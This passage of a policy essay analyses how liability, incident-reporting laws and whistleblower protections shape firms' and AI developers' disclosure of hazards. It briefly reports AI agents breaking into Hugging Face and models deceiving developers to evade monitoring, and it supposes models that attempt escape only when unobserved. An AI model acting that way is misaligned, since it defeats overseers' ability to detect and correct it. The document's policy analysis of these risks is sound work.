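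Even a small chance of a wilful-blindness finding can change a firm's decision. Suppose a firm suspects the $4m hazard, could confirm it at no cost, and would have to compensate any victims who traced their injuries even if it had not looked. If the hazard is real and the firm does not look, it pays on average $0.8m with ordinary damages, or $4m if courts find wilful blindness and award five times the harm. Looking for the hazard and fixing it is cheaper if the chance of that finding is above about 6%.

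This threat works best against a firm that has already recorded its suspicion, for instance by planning a study and then cancelling it. Without evidence of suspicion, a court can't easily distinguish wilful blindness from an honest failure to think of the risk. That evidence may also be in legal advice that remains confidential, as in the Californian rulings on Meta's research. A firm that discourages its staff from asking questions is even harder to catch.

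### Insurance, insolvency and AI

Insurance can weaken the threat of punitive damages. California does not let companies insure against them, but many other states do. An insurer could preserve the incentive to disclose by charging more to firms that hide hazards, but such a firm has a strong reason to hide them from its insurer too.

Insolvency sets a firmer limit. In the example with $6m of past harm and 20% tracing, a recall is cheaper than silence only if the firm would have to pay more than $32m when caught. At 5% tracing, the figure rises to $128m. A firm whose assets are worth less than the required payment will stay silent however large the award.

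The problem is most severe for catastrophes. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University whom Filan (2024) interviewed in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, has proposed punitive damages for catastrophic risks from AI. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he starts from the view that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Courts could not enforce an award after such a disaster, as he explains in a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, so he would make the developer pay punitive damages earlier, when a related but smaller accident occurs.

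Suppose that releasing a model creates a one in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10tn, an expected harm of $100m. Suppose it also creates a 10% chance of a $2m accident of a related kind. If courts added $1bn in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident occurred, the developer would expect to pay $100m for the catastrophic risk, and the damages would fall due while it could still pay.

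That award would be 500 times the compensation, which is hard to reconcile with *State Farm*. A court would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and experts' estimates of such chances differ by large factors. Weil's approach would also require courts to award punitive damages without proof of malice or recklessness. An advantage of this last change is that a developer could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant.

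The smaller accident also has to be a good guide to the larger risk. In a discussion of his post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that developers might learn to prevent the warning accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore base the award on how far precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the larger one. In another post for LawAI, he concedes that liability works less well against catastrophic risks that are unlikely to produce warning accidents.

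Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability and a requirement to carry more insurance as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities grow, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's summary of a talk he gave at Harvard in February 2026. Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to inspect a developer's safety work. It would also help with insolvency, though no insurer could cover a $10tn loss.

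His proposal could, however, make concealment more attractive. In the example above, a developer that reported its $2m accident would owe $1bn in punitive damages. If it hid the accident and had a 20% chance of being caught, it would expect to pay $200m. Courts could remove this advantage by awarding $5bn for a hidden accident, if the developer could pay that much. Otherwise, Weil's scheme depends on the authorities having another way to learn of such accidents, because the threat of damages would not lead developers to report them.

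## Legal duties to report hazards, from consumer products to AI

Governments can also learn of hazards by requiring firms to report them. Failing to report is then itself an offence, so a firm can be fined even if no victim traces an injury to it. American law has imposed reporting duties on makers of vehicles, consumer products and chemicals since the 1960s and 1970s. Lawmakers are now imposing them on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

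### Products, vehicles and chemicals

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum civil fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that the product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours | $120,000 per violation, up to $17.15m for a related series |
| Vehicles | The manufacturer's decision that a defect affects safety | Five working days | About $28,000 per violation, up to about $139m for a related series |
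| Chemicals | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance presents a substantial risk to health or the environment | 30 days, under EPA guidance | About $50,000 a day |

The rules for consumer products and chemicals do not let a firm wait until it is certain of a hazard before reporting it. A maker of consumer products may investigate first, but normally for no more than ten working days. The Consumer Product Safety Commission also treats the firm as knowing whatever it would have learned by following up complaints with reasonable care. The vehicle rule gives the manufacturer more discretion, because the reporting period starts when the manufacturer decides that there is a defect, although a court can find that it should have decided sooner. In 2014, GM paid $35m, then the maximum penalty, for reporting its ignition switch defect late, and Congress tripled the maximum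 the following year.

Fines of this size can change a firm's decision. Suppose the firm with the $4m hazard makes a consumer product and has a 20% chance of paying the maximum fine if it stays silent. The fine raises the expected cost of silence from $0.8m to about $4.2m, so the firm pays for the $1m fix. Silence would still be cheaper for the firm that has already caused $6m of harm, at about $5.4m compared with $6.4m for a recall.

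Managers can also go to prison for up to five years if they knowingly and wilfully fail to report. The first to be convicted, in 2023, were two executives at the American affiliate of Gree, a Chinese appliance maker. They had known for at least six months that the company's dehumidifiers could catch fire, and had kept selling them. A judge sentenced each to more than three years.

Since 2000, vehicle makers have also had to send the federal road safety regulator regular figures on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, whether or not they think a defect exists. Congress added this duty after crashes involving Firestone tyres killed more than 200 people. The duty makes it harder for a firm to delay reporting by never concluding that there is a defect, but it does not require manufacturers to gather information they do not have. Regulators also have to notice patterns in the figures.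 They considered investigating airbag failures in GM's cars in 2007 and 2010 and decided against it both times.

DuPont broke the chemical reporting law by withholding its findings on PFOA. In the early 1990s, the EPA offered to cap the fines of companies that handed over studies they should already have submitted, and it received more than 10,000. That response suggests that many other firms had ignored the duty for years, and that a safe harbour can lead firms to disclose old findings. But the law did not generally require firms to test the chemicals they sold, so it could not reveal hazards that nobody had studied.

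A report can amount to an admission, as a recall does in Ben-Shahar's model, so it matters whether victims can use it in court. The Consumer Product Safety Commission usually cannot publish a report until the firm has agreed to a remedy or the agency has begun proceedings. The firm may also deny in its report that the product is defective. But a victim's lawyer can still demand the firm's copy through discovery, and a judge then decides whether jurors see it. Vehicle defect notices and most chemical reports become public anyway.

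A narrower duty dating from 1990 gives firms more protection. A manufacturer must report when three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same model end in settlements or plaintiffs' verdicts within two years. The report does not count as an admission, and private plaintiffs cannot obtain it by subpoena or discovery. The regulator can therefore learn of secret settlements without adding to the firm's liability, at least until a recall follows.

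Some AI products already fall under these older rules. Since 2021, the road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5m civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine.

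### State laws on frontier AI

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting harm from AI models in use, since even well-designed safety rules cannot prevent every accident. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested the report in 2024, the year he vetoed a strict AI bill. In September 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

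Three states have similar laws, but only California's is in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), but developers have until 2028 to meet its requirements for safety frameworks and outside audits.

All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that they define it identically. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it means any of the following:

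- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

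A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The first three categories require actual harm. If a thief copied a model that could help make a biological weapon, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was injured. By then the authorities might already know. Only the fourth category can give an early warning, but its several conditions make it unclear whether OpenAI had to report its agents' break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can tell whether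 a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, without the kind of information a report should provide.

The reports are brief. New York requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
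| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
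| Maximum fine | $1m | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $3m | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |

The short reporting deadlines in New York and Illinois start when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains for Illinois. A developer therefore cannot delay the deadline by refusing to conclude that an incident occurred. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident.

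The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. New York counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500m, so even the smallest large developer would pay at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a first violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but New York's penalty clause mentions only large ones.

California's incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, although the state may share them with other parts of government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York has a similar exemption and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2028. New York's law gives victims no right to sue over a developer's failure to report an incident, but it preserves their rights under other laws. Unlike the 1990 law on settlements, it does not shield the reports from discovery, so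 they may later be used in court.

Other parts of the New York law can make a developer disclose a dangerous-capability finding, even though such a finding is not by itself a critical safety incident. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The summary can appear in the model's system card, a published report on its tests and safeguards. The developer must also send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of risks from models it uses internally. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must generally describe and justify what they removed.

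### The European rules

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include even a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

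A code of practice sets the deadlines, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category includes the theft of a model's weights, even if no one is hurt. Most leading Western developers signed the code's safety chapter, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but can show that they do in other ways.

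The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive, which covers lawsuits over defective products. The new version treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable to individuals for defects that cause death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or loss of personal data. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, once each member state has written it into national law.

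European courts have traditionally given plaintiffs much less access to a company's files than American courts have. Under the directive, a victim who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

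The victim must still show that the defect caused the harm. Courts will presume this too if the harm is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can benefit from a presumption of either or both.

Suppose the 20% tracing probability in the $4m example combines a 40% chance that victims suspect the product with a 50% chance that they can then prove their case. If the firm has a study that reveals the hazard, it must either hand over the study or face the presumption. If either one raises victims' chance of winning from 50% to 90%, the tracing probability becomes 36% and the expected cost of silence rises to $1.44m, so the firm pays for the $1m fix.

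A firm that never ran the study has nothing to disclose and still expects to pay only $0.8m, so the disclosure rule alone makes ignorance more attractive. The presumption for complex cases could remove this advantage if courts apply it to products that nobody tested properly. Under the directive, courts also presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. That presumption might apply to a developer that skipped the testing required by the AI Act, but no court has yet decided this.

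### Proposals in Congress

No federal law yet requires frontier developers to report incidents, and the main proposals would replace the state laws that do. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws it considers burdensome. In December 2025, the president also signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years and fined developers up to $1m a day for breaking its safety requirements, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the minimum set by state laws into a national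 maximum.

On 23 July, the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute blog post, describes its contents. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. Three of the four reporting triggers would not require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls, and loss of control. The bill would override the three state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

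The bill's incident-reporting rules are stronger than those in the laws it would replace, because developers would have to report a theft or an escape even if no one had been hurt. But the post identifies two weaknesses. The government would have no power to demand documents from a developer that filed a vague report. And if a court struck down the federal duties, the bill's override of state law could remain in force, leaving developers with no duty to report.

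House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, including one with reporting and audit requirements, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would create a duty of care for developers, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A separate bipartisan group proposed disclosure rules that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. The negotiations had stalled by the end of September, and Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the responsible committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

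### Avoiding the duty by not testing

If a developer must report only what its risk assessments reveal, and no rule sets how thorough those assessments must be, it has a reason to do them badly or not at all. Arnold and Llerena, who favour broader reporting, accept this objection but reply that the law can also set minimum requirements for the assessments.

Suppose an optional test costs a developer $1m and has a 10% chance of producing a reportable finding, which would cost the developer another $30m in delays and lost sales. The expected total cost of testing is $4m, so a developer that counts only these costs does not run the test. A fine for hiding results would not change this, because a developer that skips the test has no result to hide. If the law required the test, the developer would run it only if it expected to pay more than $4m for skipping it. New York's maximum fine of $1m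 for a first violation would be too low even if enforcement were certain. The EU's maximum of at least €15m would be enough if the developer had more than about a one in four chance of paying it.

Older laws support the reply. American pesticide makers must submit safety studies before they can sell a product and must report later evidence of harm. Makers of most other chemicals had no duty to test, which fits the gap in toxicity research that Wagner described.

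The AI laws differ in how much testing they require. In New York, a large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, and it can be fined for not following the framework. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. According to CSIS, drafts of both the New York and California laws required outside evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement. Illinois will require independent auditors to check developers' compliance from 2028. The EU's AI Act goes furthest by directly requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

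Requiring minimum testing only partly solves the problem. Regulators can prescribe tests for hazards they already know about, but AI models change quickly and a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. A developer can also run a required test without trying hard to find anything, and an outsider may struggle to tell. Arnold and Llerena suggest also making bad findings less damaging to companies, by letting them combine their results into anonymous reports. They favour regular reports over reports tied to a model's release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has argued that tying reports to releases gives companies a reason to rush their assessments.

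The state laws largely avoid the objection where they rely on actual harm, since deaths and injuries occur whether or not a developer has tested its model. But the authorities then learn of the danger late. The fourth category, deception, gives them an earlier warning. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, so developers can run such tests without creating a reportable incident. It still favours developers that monitor their models less closely in ordinary use, because they are less likely to notice deception.

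Even if developers reported honestly, a fall in the number of reports would be hard to interpret. If every escape from a test environment were reportable, a developer could train its models not to try. But as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, this might instead produce models that try only when nobody is watching, and a regulator that relied on the reports would see the same improvement in both cases.

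## Whistleblower protection as a check on concealment

When a developer reports fewer incidents, its employees often know whether its models have become safer or the company has stopped looking for incidents. Whistleblower laws limit how employers can retaliate against people who report wrongdoing or danger in their own organisation, to encourage more of them to come forward.

### How insiders change the firm's choice

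Suppose that in the $4m example, a report from an employee would raise the tracing probability from 20% to 90%, and let *r* be the probability that somebody reports. The tracing probability becomes

*0.2(1 − r) + 0.9r = 0.2 + 0.7r*

The firm pays for the $1m fix once this exceeds 25%, which requires *r* to be above about 7%. If each employee who knows of the hazard has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, eight such employees are enough. The firm that has already caused $6m of harm prefers a recall only if *r* exceeds about 63%, which would take 99 such employees.

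Firms can lower *r* again by letting fewer people know about the hazard, although the people left out may include an engineer who could have fixed it. They can also frighten those who do know. If the dismissal of a colleague halves each person's chance of reporting to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of the eight will report falls below 4%, and concealment becomes profitable again.

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Meta, copied thousands of pages of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls, and gave them to the SEC and the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021. A group of state attorneys general opened an investigation within weeks of her testimony to Congress, and the states' lawsuits ended in the 2026 settlement. The states got much of their evidence later, through discovery, but without Haugen they might not have known that the research existed.

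### Dangers that break no law

Haugen's complaints to the SEC alleged that the company had misled its investors. Describing a danger to teenagers this way made sense if she wanted legal protection, because the United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies, only many separate laws that each cover a type of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, unsafe workplaces or defrauding the government.

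Existing whistleblower protections often don't cover AI risks. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) discuss the break-in involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. If an OpenAI employee had warned a government body beforehand, it is unclear whether any law would have stopped the company from firing her. A federal statute protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, and Sayidali and colleagues name New York's as the exception.

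The new duties to report incidents narrow the gap a little, since a developer that hides a reportable incident now breaks the law and an employee can report the violation. But those duties mostly begin after someone is hurt, so an employee who thinks a planned model is too dangerous to release usually has no violation to report.

Whistleblower protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who explains that whistleblowers in California are protected when they go to the government or raise the matter inside the company, but not when they go to the press or a private safety group. He thinks disclosures to such groups probably shouldn't be protected.

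### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

In 2024, the press reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and the agreement barred signatories from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign, putting nearly $2m at risk. After the reports, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

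A firm with something to hide can use such a contract to lower *r* at little expense. The contract has the same effect as a secret settlement, except that the firm obtains silence before anyone has been hurt. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was concealing a particular hazard in 2024. Kokotajlo made a broader complaint to Fortune (2024), describing a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what staff could publish.

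In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against employees who raised concerns about risk, and to create an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed. The letter accepted that employees should protect trade secrets.

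Meta used a similar agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who published a memoir critical of the company in 2025. Meta called the book false and, citing her severance agreement, obtained an arbitrator's order that stopped her from promoting it. The order did not stop her from testifying to the Senate the following month.

### The disputes of 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister (Tech Brew, 2026), a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues report that she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety in the previous few weeks. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues remark that almost no one could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. An outsider would find it equally hard to rule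 retaliation out.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superhuman AI. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). The speaker of New York's city council then invited him to testify and urged other AI whistleblowers to come forward (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*). Coxon was mostly warning about the direction of the industry, which anyone could observe, rather than revealing a test result that a company had hidden. The same is true of most AI insiders who have spoken out so far. A law written for people who report specific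 facts might not have covered them.

The hardest case to judge came at the end of that month, when OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had let in to examine the attack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives their accounts. Korbak wrote that the company told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had not been able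 to get that access removed.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that an investigation had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Bloomberg, which Nolan cites, reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company had an ordinary security reason to object, since such details could help an attacker. But OpenAI has not published its evidence, and outsiders can't tell which account is right.

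Whichever side is right, the dismissals could discourage other staff from raising concerns. An employee who doesn't know exactly what her colleagues did wrong can't be sure she is safe from the same charge. The three researchers, who are not neutral, wrote that their former colleagues were already becoming more cautious. In a memo OpenAI released, a research leader told staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

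Bullock's reading suggests that the law would not protect the three even if their account is correct, because METR is a private organisation. This is awkward now that developers are inviting evaluators to do some of a regulator's work. A narrow fix would protect employees who answer questions from an evaluator their company appointed, without extending protection to disclosures made to whatever group an employee trusts.

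### Three laws compared

California's SB 53 contains the first American whistleblower protections written for frontier AI. A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a bill called the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties.

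| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors, trainees and shareholders | Current and former employees |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Violations of law, security weaknesses, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers |
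| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues able to investigate | The employer or a public authority; the public in some circumstances | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress or the employer |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, with court orders against retaliation and payment of legal fees | Full compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and compensatory damages |

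SB 53 protects the narrowest group of people. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that restricted eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The law's special protections don't cover a software engineer who discovers a dangerous result if her job does not involve risk, though she can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if the company has broken a rule. Under SB 53, the danger must also result from a catastrophic risk, so a chatbot that encouraged a few teenagers to harm themselves would not qualify.

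The law protects employees more strongly in its rules on proof. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors on reports every quarter.

The European directive covers many more people and puts the burden of proof on the employer once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm. Workers can report directly to an authority, and the AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. They may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. But the directive covers only reports about breaches of EU law, so its reach depends on how much the AI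 Act forbids. It was also written for people who work in Europe. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but would probably need American law to protect her job.

The federal bill deals most directly with dangers that break no law. It would protect an employee who reports that a company has failed to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have applied the same test to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. According to the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could then sue in federal court, and no employment contract or arbitration clause could waive her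 rights.

The bill has made little progress on its own. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page updated in June 2026, lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to a committee on the day it was introduced, although 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. That month, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Their amendment would cover contractors as well as employees. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee. The amendment was therefore still undecided. The draft of the Great American AI Act also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

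### What makes people report

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the SEC (7%) or the companies' auditors (10%). In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing responsibilities.

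Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. These rewards are available most often in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. Health care may differ in other ways, and the study could count only frauds that somebody exposed. The same three economists later estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds never come to light.

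Two studies examine whether paying whistleblowers deters misconduct. Since 2011, the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1m. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies whose staff could already claim similar ones under state laws. Fraud became 12% to 22% less likely at the newly exposed companies. Leder-Luis, in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, examined whistleblower lawsuits over Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Settlements of $1.9bn were followed by savings of about $18.9bn over five years as providers billed less. He studied large, successful lawsuits, so the typical one probably saves much less.

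Protecting whistleblowers can help even without a reward. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that workers filed more workplace safety complaints after states increased unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Safety complaints are closer to hazard disclosure than reports of accounting fraud are, although a missing guard rail is much easier to recognise than a misaligned model.

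In 2016, Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, gave the American road safety regulator internal documents indicating that the company was recalling too few cars with engines that could seize up and sometimes catch fire. Hyundai dismissed him and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In 2020, Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties totalling $210m, including $81m in cash, over late and inadequate recalls. Kim waited five years without knowing whether he would get anything, until the regulator awarded him more than $24m in 2021. It was the regulator's first award under a programme that Congress had created in 2015.

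A programme like this would offer AI employees little under current state laws, because it pays whistleblowers a share of the fines. Even 30% of California's maximum fine would be only $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. The EU's much larger fines could fund a large reward, but its directive doesn't provide for one. The federal bill doesn't either. It offers double back pay, but only to people who can prove retaliation, so it would not compensate someone whose career suffers in ways she cannot prove.

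### False alarms, trade secrets and missing records

Rewards and protection also attract mistaken and frivolous reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Reports about AI could also include many sincere false alarms, because experts disagree about which test results are alarming. The harm from a false alarm depends on who hears it. A confidential report to an agency with competent staff takes some of their time, while a public accusation can drive away a company's customers before anyone has checked it. This supports the European approach, which protects people who report to an authority if they reasonably believe what they report, and sets stricter conditions for going public. That approach works only if the authority can judge the reports it receives, and few governments have many people who can.

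The need for secrecy is a more serious objection to whistleblower protection in AI than in most industries. Details of a model's design are worth a great deal to competitors, and a full account of a dangerous capability could help someone use it. Confidential reports to government avoid most of this problem. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law therefore lacks this immunity, and she also lacks most protection against dismissal. The accusation against Kim shows how easily a company can describe a safety report as theft.

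The objection that best fits the economic models is that companies will respond to leaks by producing less information that could be leaked. In Lee's model, the risk that a whistleblower reveals a bad result discourages a firm from testing at all. Meta may have reacted more mildly. In 2025, current and former employees gave Congress documents about the company's research on young users of virtual reality. They said Meta's lawyers had responded to Haugen's disclosures by suggesting that researchers on sensitive subjects either involve a lawyer, which could make their messages confidential, or describe their findings more vaguely. Meta said that the employees had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety.

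AI developers would find it harder than most companies to stop keeping records, because they need test results to build their models, and software automatically logs much of what happens. But developers have more freedom to choose which dangers to test for and how plainly to describe the results. Whistleblower protection therefore works better when the law also requires a minimum level of testing. An employee may then know that the company skipped a required test, and can report it, even if nobody wrote down why.

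Companies can also give staff less reason to report problems externally. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports that employees of American public companies had made through internal hotlines. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. The hotlines may not have caused this difference, since well-run companies may both encourage more reports and break fewer rules. But the finding suggests that a company with many internal reports is not necessarily more dangerous, and that a lack of reports is poor evidence of safety.

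## What AI developers have published and withheld

Most of what outsiders know about dangerous AI models, including some unflattering findings, was disclosed by the developers themselves rather than whistleblowers. Developers have also published some findings late and withheld others, though the evidence of this is less complete.

### Where findings appear

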